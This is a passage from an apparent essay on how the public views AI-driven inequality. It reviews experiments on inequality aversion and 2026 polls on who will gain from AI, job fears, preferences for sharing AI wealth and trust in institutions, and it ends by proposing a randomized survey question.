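The first figure combines two very different changes, because the ratio falls when the poor gain or the rich lose. In the society with a ratio of 11, raising bottom incomes by about $1,500 would cut it by one unit, and so would lowering top incomes by $15,000. Respondents cared far more about bottom incomes than top incomes. They would accept a loss of $4,414 in middle incomes to raise bottom incomes by $1,000, but a loss of only $56 to raise top incomes by the same amount. If they had wanted to pull down the rich, the $56 figure would have been negative, because they would have accepted a loss to make top incomes lower.

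The middle group is three times as large as each of the others, so $1,000 for every household at the bottom or the top adds up to the same amount as $333 from every household in the middle. The table compares the answers with two simple rules.

| | Middle income given up to raise bottom incomes by $1,000 | Middle income given up to raise top incomes by $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | $4,414 | $56 |
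| Rule 1: every dollar counts equally | $333 | $333 |
| Rule 2: a dollar counts 72 percent less each time the recipient's income doubles | about $4,100 | about $52 |

Rule 2 comes close to both answers even though it ignores the gap between people. Under this rule, a dollar's value depends only on how much its recipient already has, as it would for someone who gives priority to the worst off. A utilitarian who thinks that money does far more good for the poor could give the same answers, and the experiment can't distinguish the two views because it described incomes, not welfare. The close match also depends on respondents having taken the sizes of the groups into account. If they instead compared one household with another, they gave the rich less weight than a rule of this kind would predict, though still not a negative weight.

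### Differences between parties and people

Democrats would give up $3,249 of average income to cut the ratio by one unit, independents $2,970 and Republicans $2,029. Most of this disagreement is about the rich. Republicans would give up $197 of middle income to raise top incomes by $1,000, while the figures for Democrats and independents were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The differences between the parties on raising bottom incomes were small enough to be due to chance.

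Preferences also vary widely within each party. In a second questionnaire, Lara and Shores adjusted each offer to the person's previous answer, which let them estimate individual preferences. About 26 percent of respondents would give up nothing to reduce the ratio, and about 25 percent would give up at least $9,343 per unit. But about two-thirds of those who would pay nothing for equality would pay something for mobility. They might object to AI creating an underclass only if it were permanent.

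Self-interest explained little of people's choices. A random 80 percent of respondents were told that they would never take part in the societies they were judging, and the rest were told that they or someone they knew might live there. The first group would give up $2,752 per unit and the second $2,704. People with middle incomes were willing to lower incomes like their own to help the poor, and people with high incomes put no detectable value on raising top incomes. The poorest respondents did put the most value on raising bottom incomes, and would give up $6,905 of middle income for a $1,000 increase, compared with $3,142 among the richest.

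Neither was a demanding test of people's generosity. The survey didn't tell respondents what they would earn, and their choices cost them nothing. In a two-worlds question, by contrast, respondents know both their income and their position, which may be why more of their answers reflect a wish to be ahead.

### The price of a wider gap after AI

If AI raised the ratio of top to bottom incomes by eight units, from 11 to 19, average income would have to rise by about $22,000, at $2,744 per unit, for the average American to find the change acceptable. The figure is about $26,000 for Democrats and $16,000 for Republicans. In a society with the median incomes from the experiment, where the average is about $71,000, $22,000 is a 31 percent rise. These figures assume that each extra unit is equally bad. The formula that Lara and Shores fitted to the choices uses percentage changes instead, and it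 gives about $18,500 rather than $22,000.

Either sum is small next to a boom that multiplies the average by eight. But putting a single dollar value on the ratio is misleading, because respondents care who gains and who loses. The ratio reaches 19 if top incomes rise from $163,000 to $283,000 while everyone else's stay the same, a change the average respondent would mildly approve of. It also reaches 19 if top incomes stay the same and bottom incomes fall from $15,000 to about $8,600, which the average respondent would consider about as bad as a $28,000 cut in middle incomes.

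By the same estimates, the richest fifth would have to gain about $79,000 per household to make up for each $1,000 that the poorest fifth lost. That number is very rough, since the $56 estimate it is based on is barely distinguishable from zero. The estimates still suggest that the average respondent would welcome the boom in the opening example but would probably reject one that left Ana poorer, even if total output grew enormously.

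The experiment can't show that this holds for gaps as large as those AI might create. Its figures were based on differences between American metropolitan areas, so bottom incomes ranged from $10,000 to $23,000 and top incomes from $126,000 to $209,000. Chloe's $840,000 is four times the highest top income any respondent saw. Someone who doesn't mind the richest fifth earning another $10,000 may strongly object to a few owners earning another trillion, especially if she fears what they could do with it.

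A smaller problem is that about 68 percent of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, far above the national share, and graduates tended to be willing to give up less income for equality. Lara and Shores also warn that people who prefer a more equal society may not support the policies that would produce it. Half of Republicans would give up about $1,000 of average income for a one-unit cut in the ratio, but many of them might refuse if the cut required government action.

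### Being behind and being ahead

The weak reaction to top incomes is surprising in light of laboratory experiments, in which many people pay to make a richer person poorer. Economists often describe this behaviour with a model that Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999. For two people, it is

satisfaction = own income − *α* × (amount behind) − *β* × (amount ahead).

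Only one of the two amounts can be above zero, since a person can't be both ahead of and behind the same person. With more people, each amount is an average over all the others. The parameter *α* measures dislike of being behind, and *β* measures dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is at least zero, less than one and no larger than *α*, so being behind feels at least as bad as being ahead by the same amount.

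Someone who is ahead and has a *β* of 0.5 doesn't mind whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to the other person. Someone who is behind and has an *α* of 4 would give up a dollar to make the other person $1.25 poorer. Fehr and Schmidt infer from bargaining experiments that at least some people have an *α* that high.

Applied to the three people in the opening example, the boom changes their satisfaction by the following amounts, in thousands of dollars.

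| | Change in satisfaction | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 − 390*α* | Anyone with an *α* above about 0.05 |
| Ben | 40 − 370*α* − 10*β* | Anyone with an *α* above about 0.11 |
| Chloe | 780 − 750*β* | Nobody, since *β* is below one |

If *α* is zero, all three are better off, however much they dislike being ahead. So in this model, opposition to the boom comes from people who dislike being behind. People who only dislike being ahead would vote for it, and those who ended up in Chloe's position might then want to share some of the gains.

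The model assumes that people care only about how their own position compares with others', so Ana minds the gap between herself and Chloe but not the one between Ben and Chloe. Such a person would have no reason to care about inequality in a society she would never join, but Lara and Shores's respondents cared about it as much as they did about inequality in one they would join. Their answers must therefore come from some other concern, and sympathy for the poor is the obvious candidate.

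Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality aversion predicts support for public and private redistribution*, used real money to measure how much about 9,000 Danes of working age disliked being ahead of others and being behind them. In one task, a participant could take 188 kroner and give a stranger the same, or take 212 and leave the stranger 112. Choosing the equal split suggests that she dislikes being ahead. In another, she could take 188 kroner for each of them, or take 212 while the stranger got 264. Anyone who chose the equal split here was levelling down at her own expense, since it left both people with less money.

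The Danes also said whether they agreed that the government should do more to reduce income differences. Controlling for income, education, beliefs about the causes of inequality and many other factors, people with the strongest dislike of being ahead were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree than those with the weakest. The difference was about the same for dislike of being behind.

The two dislikes were linked to charitable giving in opposite ways. Tax records showed that about 12 percent of participants had given to humanitarian aid. People who most disliked being ahead were 8 percentage points more likely to give than those who disliked it least, while people who most disliked being behind were 5 to 6 points less likely. The model predicts this because a tax can reduce what richer people have, whereas a donation leaves you further behind them. Someone who resents AI fortunes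 might therefore vote to tax them without giving more of her own money to the poor.

### People who help the poor without wanting to hurt the rich

*Social Preferences and Redistributive Politics* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) used similar tasks to sort people in Switzerland into groups by how they divided money. About half were inequality averse, meaning they paid to raise a poorer stranger's payoff and to lower a richer one's. About 35 percent were altruistic, meaning they paid to help a poorer stranger but almost never to hurt a richer one. The remaining 15 percent mostly kept what they could. *Beliefs about inequality and the nature of support for redistribution* (Henkel, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the same shares in a later Swiss sample.

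If half of the population will pay to make a richer stranger poorer, it seems odd that Americans would give up nothing to lower top incomes. One explanation is that the American figure is an average, so people who wanted to lower top incomes could have cancelled out people who wanted to raise them. The party differences suggest that some of this happened. Another explanation is that the Swiss participants were comparing themselves with someone who got more money than they did for no reason, whereas the Americans were judging groups in a society they didn't belong to.

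Lara and Shores cite an earlier study that supports the second explanation. Its participants were indifferent to incomes at the top but preferred to reduce incomes just above their own. If that is typical, people would resent an AI engineer next door more than a trillionaire. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts the opposite, because in it, having an income further below someone else's always bothers people more.

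The Swiss groups also differed in their politics. Fehr and colleagues asked about policies that matched or closely resembled ones from recent national votes. Inequality-averse people strongly supported limiting the highest pay in a company to 20 times the lowest, and raising taxes on the rich. Altruists' support was only about half as strong and not reliably different from that of selfish people. Both inequality-averse people and altruists favoured redistribution in general much more than selfish people did, especially among those with above-median incomes.

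Henkel and colleagues tested whether people respond to the size of the gap. Their 1,031 participants guessed on average that the top 1 percent received 54 percent of Swiss income; the true figure was 12 percent. The researchers told half of them the truth and then gave everyone 20 francs, which they could keep or donate to campaigners for or against a higher tax on the capital income of the richest 1 percent. Learning that the gap was smaller than they had thought made inequality-averse people donate less to the campaign for the tax, but had essentially no effect on altruists or selfish people.

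Altruists had no reason to change their minds, since the share of the top 1 percent is weak evidence of how the poor are doing. If the effect also works in reverse, reports of enormous AI fortunes would increase the demand for taxes among roughly half the population. The others would respond only to news about people at the bottom or their own prospects.

### A guaranteed minimum

Group discussions produced a result closer to the altruists' view. In the experiments reported in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's *Choosing Justice* (1992), small groups of students had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before they knew what each member would receive. They could choose the highest average income, the highest income for the poorest, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, or the highest average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom.

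This example applies these principles to the AI boom. It assumes that higher taxes on Chloe shrink the total, and that the group sets the minimum at $60,000 and the maximum gap at $400,000. Incomes are in thousands of dollars.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 40 | 80 | 840 | 320 | Highest average |
| Moderate tax | 70 | 90 | 740 | 300 | Highest average with a minimum |
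| High tax | 120 | 130 | 500 | 250 | Highest average with a limited gap |
| Very high tax | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | Highest income for the poorest |

Most groups chose to guarantee a minimum and then make the average as high as possible, which here would mean the moderate tax. They usually didn't choose to limit the gap directly, and they rarely chose to make the poorest as well off as possible, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Their choice is close to Frankfurt's sufficiency view, except that they also wanted the highest possible average.

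Any of the students could have ended up with the lowest income, so a cautious student who cared about nobody else would also have chosen a minimum income. But self-protection can't explain why Lara and Shores's respondents put so much weight on the lowest incomes in societies where they would never live. Together, the two experiments make it likely that people want a minimum for others as well as for themselves.

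The students may also have been more tolerant of a gap because they didn't know which side of it they would be on. They chose before anyone was rich or poor, whereas participants in the Danish and Swiss experiments could see that a particular stranger was getting more than they were. Voters facing the AI boom would be somewhere in between. Most would know that they didn't own an AI company, but many wouldn't know whether their own job would survive.

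### Whether anyone earned the gap

All of these experiments leave out where the money came from, which can change people's answers. In the Danish study, beliefs about the causes of inequality predicted support for redistribution about four times as strongly as either dislike did. *What do people value in equality?* (Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on these beliefs, including an experiment by Grimalda and Pipke in the United Kingdom, Germany, Sweden, Italy and Poland.

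Participants in that experiment decided what to do about two workers, one of whom had a higher wage purely through luck. They could leave the wages alone, make them more equal before the work began, or make the final incomes more equal afterwards. Making the wages more equal gives the workers a more equal opportunity but still lets the harder worker earn more.

| Choice | Share of participants |
|---|---|
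| More equal opportunities | 38.7% |
| No redistribution | 35.2% |
| More equal outcomes | 25.6% |

People who chose to redistribute closed about three-quarters of the wage gap on average. The share who left the wages alone ranged from 23.6 percent in Germany to 45 percent in Poland, even though the lucky worker had done nothing to deserve the advantage. If they felt the same about AI fortunes, about a third of these Europeans would accept a gap that depended entirely on who happened to own the right shares.

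The largest group wanted people to start from similar wages and then keep what they earned, but equal wages would give no one an opportunity if AI left nobody with work worth paying for. This group might decide that equal opportunity then required equal shares in the machines, or give up on equal opportunity and join one of the other groups. The experiment can't show which they would choose, because both of its workers had work to do.

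Almås and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study of fairness, with 65,000 people in 60 countries. Grimalda and colleagues describe how participants saw one person with the equivalent of $5 and another with nothing, and could move money between them. The first person had won either a contest or a random draw. Canadians accepted far more inequality when the winner had earned the money, but in India the reason made almost no difference. On a scale from 0 for an equal split to 1 for leaving everything with one person, the average level of inequality people accepted was about 0.3 in Canada and Brazil and about 0.7 in China.

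Public reactions to AI wealth may therefore differ between countries. An heir to an AI fortune would find it harder to justify in a country like Canada, where people care a great deal about merit, than in one where people tolerate large inequalities whatever their cause. The five-dollar prize was also very small, and participants had no reason to fear the winner would use it to gain power over them.

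People judge both the rich and the poor on merit. In another experiment in the review, some of the richest and poorest Americans could transfer money from a real entrepreneur to a real person on a low income. They transferred less if the poor person worked fewer than six hours a day, and this mattered more than how hard the entrepreneur worked. Whether the entrepreneur had created many jobs or patents made almost no difference. The public may therefore give the founders of AI companies little credit for their inventions, and could blame people for not working even if they lost their jobs to AI.

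The review also cites work by Peter Andre, who found that people reward effort without allowing for circumstances that make effort less worthwhile. They may therefore not excuse someone whose job no longer exists. If this habit survived automation, support for people without work could remain low even after working had become pointless. The habit might weaken once most voters, or their children, were out of work.

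### What people expect inequality to do

Some people object to inequality because of what they think it will cause. For *The Consequences of Inequality*, Lobeck and Støstad (2023) surveyed 6,731 Americans about this. In the part of the sample they used to describe these beliefs, 62 percent said that more inequality changes society for the worse, and 12 percent said for the better. The rest expected no effect, or expected the good and bad effects to cancel out.

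| Expected effect of more economic inequality | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| More crime | 74% |
| More social unrest | 70% |
| Less trust between people | 67% |
| More corruption | 66% |
| Worse quality of life for people with the same income | 59% |
| Worse democratic institutions | 57% |
| Less economic growth | 51% |

The quality-of-life question is the closest to Ben's situation because it asked respondents to compare people with the same income in more and less equal societies. Most thought people in the less equal society would live worse. Eighty-nine percent said inequality had no effect on the number of daylight hours, so respondents weren't simply blaming it for everything the survey mentioned. Seventy-two percent said extremely high inequality would definitely or maybe make societal collapse significantly more likely.

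To test whether these beliefs affect politics, Lobeck and Støstad showed some respondents videos. One described how unequal places tend to have more crime and less trust, and people who watched it became more supportive of redistribution. Two shorter videos on the same theme had no statistically reliable effect. A video about fairness, which compared the growth of productivity, typical wages and top incomes, had a larger effect than any of them and made more people angry.

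People disagreed less about the consequences of inequality than about its fairness. Democrats were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to expect harm from inequality, but the gap was 30 to 35 points on whether the distribution of income was fair. Rich and poor respondents were about equally likely to expect harm. Even a selfish person can worry about crime, so warnings about instability might persuade voters who wouldn't respond to an appeal for fairness.

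These are beliefs about the effects of inequality, and they may be wrong. Lobeck and Støstad acknowledge that most of the evidence linking inequality to social problems across whole societies is correlational, because researchers can't randomly assign countries to be more unequal. The link with crime might also depend on poverty, in which case a boom that doubled Ana's income could reduce crime while increasing inequality.

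The same beliefs may have influenced Lara and Shores's results. Their descriptions covered income and mobility but not crime, trust or democracy, so respondents could have assumed that the more equal society was safer. Part of the $2,744 may therefore be a payment for safety. If respondents blamed crime on poverty, that would also help explain why they cared so much about bottom incomes and so little about top ones. An experiment that stated each society's crime rate could test this, and would show how much of the objection to an AI boom might disappear if crime stayed low.

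## What the public expects and wants from AI wealth

Pollsters have asked people directly who will gain from AI, a subject most experiments on inequality don't mention. Many respondents expect the gains to go mainly to other people. They could mind this for at least four reasons: they dislike inequality itself, fear losing their own income, want to keep working, or distrust the people who would control the money. The reason matters because a guaranteed income would ease the fear of poverty but wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to keep working.

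### Who people expect to gain

The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,549 adult US citizens from 9 to 11 May 2026 and asked how likely it was that AI would "create economic gains that benefit everyone". 8 percent thought this very likely and 28 percent somewhat likely. The other 64 percent thought it unlikely, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans (YouGov, 2026).

The question doesn't mention a gap. Ana, Ben and Chloe all gain from the AI boom, so a respondent who expected such a boom should answer "very likely" even if she hated the idea. If the 64 percent took the question literally, they doubted that AI would make everyone better off in absolute terms. Some may have expected it to help nine people in ten and ruin the tenth. Others may have read "benefit everyone" as "benefit everyone fairly", in which case their answers reflect a view about the gap.

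A month later, from 11 to 16 June, Ipsos asked American workers who would benefit from the widespread use of AI at work. Its *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) covered 1,533 people aged 18 to 75 who had jobs or were loosely attached to the workforce. Groundwork Collaborative, which Semafor describes as liberal, sponsored the survey.

| Who will benefit | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Only business owners and executives | 16% |
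| Mostly business owners and executives | 35% |
| Owners, executives and workers equally | 27% |
| Mostly workers | 5% |
| Only workers | 1% |
| Nobody | 14% |
| No answer | 3% |

Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports as its main finding that 51 percent of respondents named owners and executives as the beneficiaries of AI, while 6 percent named workers. But 68 percent chose an answer in which workers get at least some of the benefit, and only the 30 percent who answered "only owners" or "nobody" expected workers to get nothing. Anyone who expected a boom like the one in the opening example, where Chloe receives 93 percent of the gains, would answer "mostly owners" whether they welcomed or dreaded it.

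Ipsos also had workers choose between two statements about AI in American workplaces. Thirty percent thought it would improve working life by freeing people from repetitive tasks, and 67 percent thought it would make working life worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers". At least 35 percent of the sample must therefore have expected both that workers would share in the benefits and that work would get worse. These beliefs are compatible, since a worker could expect higher pay and a more stressful job. But the negative statement combines several complaints, so it would appeal to workers who fear losing their wages, who fear a more demanding boss, or who simply don't want to lose work they love.

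People outside the United States also expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. In September 2026, Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* reported pessimism about jobs and economic inequality in a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news summary of the survey, gives figures for individual countries. In all of them, more people expected AI to widen the gap than to narrow it. The share expecting a wider gap was 54 percent in South Korea, 52 percent in Australia and 46 percent in the United States. Pakistanis were the most hopeful, but only 24 percent expected a narrower gap.

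Americans have similar expectations about the gap between countries. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June, 51 percent expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries and 7 percent expected AI to narrow it. Respondents could also answer that AI would not make much difference or that they weren't sure, but they couldn't say whether they minded a wider gap.

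People who expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor can still think it will improve their own lives. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern across the 37 countries in a Gallup survey published in September, though worry was high in Western countries.

### Fear of losing a job

In the same Economist/YouGov poll, about half of respondents were very or somewhat worried about AI replacing jobs that they and their families depended on. This fear differs from doubt about shared gains, because the two vary with age in opposite ways. Adults under 30 were the most hopeful age group, and 45 percent of them thought AI was likely to benefit everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. Yet 60 percent of adults under 30 were very or somewhat worried about jobs, more than in the population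 as a whole.

People who worried about jobs or thought shared gains unlikely were more often pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society. Among people who were very worried about jobs, 74 percent were pessimistic, compared with 35 percent of those who weren't worried at all. Among people who thought shared gains unlikely, 69 percent were pessimistic. Overall, 51 percent of Americans were pessimistic, and people who thought shared gains unlikely account for about 44 of those 51 percentage points. The other 7 points came from the 36 percent of Americans who thought shared gains likely, so only about 19 percent of that group were pessimistic.

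Doubt that the gains from AI will be shared divides pessimists from other people even more sharply than fear for jobs does. But neither link shows what caused the pessimism, since someone who dislikes AI because of fake videos may give a gloomy answer to every question about it.

Americans are also more worried about jobs in general than about their own. In Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), 71 percent expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. But in the Ipsos survey, only 6 percent of employed people expected AI to replace their own job, and 34 percent expected it to improve their job. Young and Mendez, in *What workers are saying about AI*, conclude that most workers don't expect to lose their jobs but don't think they are the ones who will gain.

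More people worry about their own jobs than the 6 percent suggests. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March and found that 29 percent worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Excluding the 30 percent of the sample who weren't working, about 41 percent were worried. Groundwork Collaborative reports that 10 percent of workers earning under $50,000 expected AI to replace their jobs, twice the share among high earners, and that Black workers were three times as likely as white workers to expect this.

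The Annenberg survey also shows that people can be pessimistic about AI's effect on the economy and still expect it to do good elsewhere. Only 19 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy over the next ten years, while 38 percent expected a negative one. For medical research, 57 percent expected a positive effect and 16 percent a negative one. Ana might therefore look forward to new medicines from AI but doubt that it would ever raise her income. Politicians could appeal to voters like her by offering better health, even if those voters wouldn't believe a promise of money.

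### What people want done with the money

Support for sharing AI wealth is broad as long as the question is vague. Just Capital, a US nonprofit that polls the public about business, reports in *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* that nearly two-thirds of Americans want everyone to receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Support is 75 percent among Democrats, 62 percent among Republicans and 57 percent among independents. The newsletter that announced the result gives neither the sample size nor the exact question.

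A payment of $100 a year would count as a direct financial benefit, so the 65 percent figure doesn't measure how much of Chloe's fortune people would take. It also includes people with different aims. Some may want to narrow the gap, while others may need the money or believe that AI companies owe the public something.

The survey firm Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) covers a much more drastic plan, a proposed law that would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. The firm surveyed 1,690 US adults about it from 18 to 29 June. Sixty-nine percent supported it. Another randomly chosen group read that the plan came from Senator Bernie Sanders, and 64 percent of them supported it. Among Republicans, support was 59 percent without his name and 48 percent with it, so some people were evidently judging the senator as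 well as the plan.

This proposal would greatly narrow the gap in ownership, but its supporters may care more about income from the fund or a say in how the companies behave. In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, Stanciuc (2026) says the main objections are that the law would violate property rights and discourage investment. She also cautions that wording can affect the result.

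Arguments against a policy can also change people's minds. For *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), CSAIP, a group that develops policies for spreading AI's gains, worked with the pollster Blue Rose Research to test 79 economic policies. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy, then had to choose whether to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. Sixty-one of the policies still had more supporters than opponents, and the twelve most popular each had at least 70 percent support.

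Policies on jobs and training drew significantly more support than taxes, income support or public ownership. This could reflect an attachment to work, but CSAIP notes that taxes and ownership schemes were also the least familiar ideas in the survey. People may hesitate to support a fund they have never heard of, even if they would welcome the money from it.

An earlier Blue Rose poll combined two aims in one question. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, 55 percent agreed that tech companies "should not be able to make unlimited profits from AI" and should pay for the American jobs it eliminates. Someone who objects to inequality and wants a limit on fortunes would agree, but so might someone who objects to the harm to workers and would let a company earn any amount if it compensated the people it replaced.

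Pollsters also disagree about whether people want cash. In the Just Capital survey, a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits was the first choice of every group except the youngest adults, who preferred public ownership, share transfers and spending on retraining and AI safety. But Blue Rose Research (2026) concludes that voters want the government to protect people and make the economy fairer rather than "hand out checks". Fortune (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a Milken/Harris poll from May, in which workers supported insurance against lower wages, free training at community colleges and advance notice of layoffs. Only 27 percent of those workers expected to be better off in five years, compared with 68 percent of business leaders.

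The polls may conflict because the pollsters described different problems. Just Capital asked how to share the wealth that companies were making, and cash is an obvious way to do that. Blue Rose and Milken/Harris asked about disruption to people's jobs. A worker who might lose a 20-year career could want both a cheque and a new job, but may reject the cheque if it sounds like a replacement for the job.

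### The dialogue in 64 countries

The most detailed evidence on what people want comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. The organisation, which gathers public views on AI, worked with the Windfall Trust to survey 1,041 people in 64 countries. Participants answered fixed questions, gave reasons in their own words, and voted on one another's reasons.

Most respondents had mixed feelings about AI. Seventy-two percent said it had noticeably or profoundly improved their daily lives, while 60 percent expected it to reduce the number of good jobs over the next decade. Six in ten knew someone who had lost a job to automation, and 40 percent expected their own jobs to be automated within ten years.

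Participants then considered two societies in which AI handled most tasks. In the "Guaranteed Jobs Society," people would still work, with shorter hours and better conditions. In the "Guaranteed Income Society," work would no longer be central to life. Fifty-two percent preferred the jobs society and 39 percent preferred the income society. The jobs society led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, and by about six points in North America. People in financial difficulty also preferred it, except those who disliked their job, who split about evenly.

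This is some of the best evidence that people are attached to work and not only to their wages, because the second society also guaranteed an income. Sixty percent agreed that working was part of their purpose in life, and 59 percent agreed that meaningful work gives people purpose, stability and social connection. When participants ranked their priorities for the future, 35 percent put meaningful work in their top three, not far behind food and water at 38 percent and healthcare at 43 percent.

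But participants were choosing between a guaranteed income and jobs with better hours and conditions than today's. Only 27 percent said their present job met their own standard for a good one. Some of the support for jobs may also have come from worry about how other people would behave without them. Fifty-nine percent agreed that a society without jobs would risk more crime and drug problems, which a person could believe while still being happy to stop working herself.

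Supporters of a guaranteed income also valued purpose. Sixty-two percent agreed that people could do meaningful things without having to work to survive. So even this question doesn't neatly separate people who care about purpose from people who care about money. A participant who shared Rudolf Laine's worry about depending on other people's kindness could also have chosen the jobs society because she thought a job was harder to take away, even if she didn't enjoy work.

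Participants in the dialogue also considered why AI wealth should be shared. Forty-six percent favored sharing it because AI relies on shared human knowledge, 32 percent wanted compensation for lost jobs, and 13 percent thought companies owed people for training AI on their data without consent. Compensation for lost jobs was chosen by 41 percent of Europeans, compared with 39 percent for shared knowledge, and by half of participants in the Middle East and North Africa.

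None of these reasons depends on disliking the gap itself. The argument from shared knowledge is about fairness. If everyone's ancestors helped create what AI learned from, Chloe has taken something that partly belongs to Ana, and Ana has a claim to a share even if she is already comfortable. The argument for compensation is closer to the fear of losing income, and it would justify payments only until displaced workers had recovered their losses. The choice of reason therefore affects who should be paid and for how long.

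Participants favoured need when deciding where the money should go first. Sixty-four percent would start with the poorest regions even if AI hadn't caused their poverty, and 55 percent would give larger amounts to fewer people in real need instead of spreading a limited budget thinly. These answers fit both priority to the worst off and inequality aversion. A question about levelling down would distinguish the two, but the dialogue's questions were all about how to use a fund.

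The answers about cash depended heavily on what the fund was for. The table compares them with the American results.

| Who asked | Subject of the question | How cash did |
|---|---|---|
| Just Capital | Sharing the wealth of AI companies | First choice in nearly every group |
| CSAIP | Policies for AI's economic effects | Income support did worse than jobs and training |
| Collective Intelligence Project | What a community should get if AI automates many jobs | Last, with 10%; free public services got 57% |
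| Collective Intelligence Project | How a global AI fund should deliver its resources | First, with 67%; government grants or better public services got 9% |

At least 24 percent of the dialogue's participants must have chosen public services for their community but direct cash from the global fund. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. That would explain the difference, and 49 percent named corruption as a concern about such a fund, more than named any other concern. But a global fund is also an unlikely body to run a local hospital, so even participants who fully trust their government might prefer that the fund send cash.

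The dialogue doesn't measure what share of the world's population holds any of these views. Its participants came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had reliable internet access and were mostly urban, and 67 percent were under 35. Almost all encountered AI at least weekly. If young people elsewhere worry about their jobs as much as young Americans do, the sample may overstate the demand for guaranteed work.

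The numbers for small groups are especially uncertain, because the 1,041 participants came from 64 countries, an average of about 16 per country. For example, 75 percent of participants in Indonesia agreed that a guaranteed income would breed "laziness, corruption, and decadence", compared with 10 percent of Buddhist participants. A difference that large could be real, but it may come from the answers of only a few dozen people. The Collective Intelligence Project describes the exercise as a structured dialogue, not a representative poll.

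### Whom people trust with the money

A promise to share AI wealth means little to people who don't trust whoever makes it. In the dialogue, 56 percent of participants distrusted their government to do what is right, and 27 percent trusted it. More participants agreed (38 percent) than disagreed (28 percent) that AI would make better decisions than elected governments about how AI affects their lives. However, the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* found that participants in earlier rounds trusted chatbots but not the companies that make them.

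Fifty-two percent of participants wanted a small team of experts to run a new global fund, but 69 percent wanted a large representative council to run it once it operated worldwide. Forty-eight percent would choose the council's members by expertise, 34 percent by election and 11 percent by government appointment. The preference for a council suggests that many participants cared about more than the size of their payments.

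According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the comparison. The average was 54 percent, and Singapore's share was 81 percent. Yet Americans trust AI companies even less. In the Verasight survey, 49 percent wanted the government to have the final say in disputes over AI safety, while 15 percent wanted the companies to have it. Only 9 percent thought the companies' proposals for regulation were a genuine attempt to protect the public.

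This leaves people wanting help from institutions they don't trust. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. But few thought either party was better at handling AI. "Protecting workers" could mean preserving their jobs or paying them when the jobs are gone, so the poll shows that people want action but not which kind.

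Distrust may also explain some of the concern about inequality in general. Pew Research Center's *Economic Inequality Seen as Major Challenge Around the World* (2025) reports a spring 2024 survey of 36 countries, in which a median of 54 percent called the gap between rich and poor a very big problem in their country. When asked about causes, a median of 60 percent pointed to the political influence of the rich. Some of these people might accept Chloe's fortune if she couldn't use it to choose the government. Others would object anyway, but both groups could give the same answer when asked how big a problem the gap is.

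### A question that would separate the motives

The existing polls leave too much to the respondent's imagination. Someone who hears that AI will "benefit everyone" has to guess how much she would have, how much the owners would have, whether she would still work and whether anyone could stop her income. A better question would state all four and vary them at random, like this:

> Suppose that in ten years AI does much of the work in your country. After allowing for changes in prices, your household and almost every other household have [**twice as much income as now** / **a quarter less income than now**]. The owners of the largest AI companies have [**twice** / **a thousand times**] their present income. You [**still have a job that you like** / **no longer have a job**], and your household's income is the same either way. [**An independent fund guarantees this income, and no company or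 politician can stop it** / **The AI companies pay part of this income and could stop at any time**]. Would you prefer this future, or for things to stay as they are now?

Each respondent would see one randomly chosen version of each part, which makes 16 possible futures. To measure dislike of the gap, researchers would compare people who read that the owners had twice their present income with people who read that the owners had a thousand times their present income. If 60 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second preferred the AI future, the larger incomes would have reduced support by 10 points. With 2,000 respondents, each group would have about 1,000 people, and the difference would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

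The other parts work the same way. The change in household income would measure how much people care about absolute welfare, though it would combine worry about their own income with sympathy for others. Another version in which only the respondent's household lost money could help separate the two. The sentence about jobs would measure attachment to work, because income stays the same with or without a job. The sentence about who pays would measure distrust.

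Researchers could also test whether people want jobs partly for financial security. If people wanted a job much more when the companies could stop paying than when the fund guaranteed their income, a wish for security would explain part of their apparent attachment to work. If they wanted it equally in both cases, purpose or social connection would be a better explanation.

A thousandfold fortune might still alarm people because of the power it would bring. To measure that fear, researchers could tell half the respondents that strict laws kept the owners' money out of politics. This would help only if respondents believed it, so researchers should also ask them how likely they think it is that the laws would work and that they would receive the income. If the size of the fortunes mattered only to people who doubted these promises, distrust would be a better explanation than dislike of the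 gap.

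## How people respond when experiments vary AI's gains and losses

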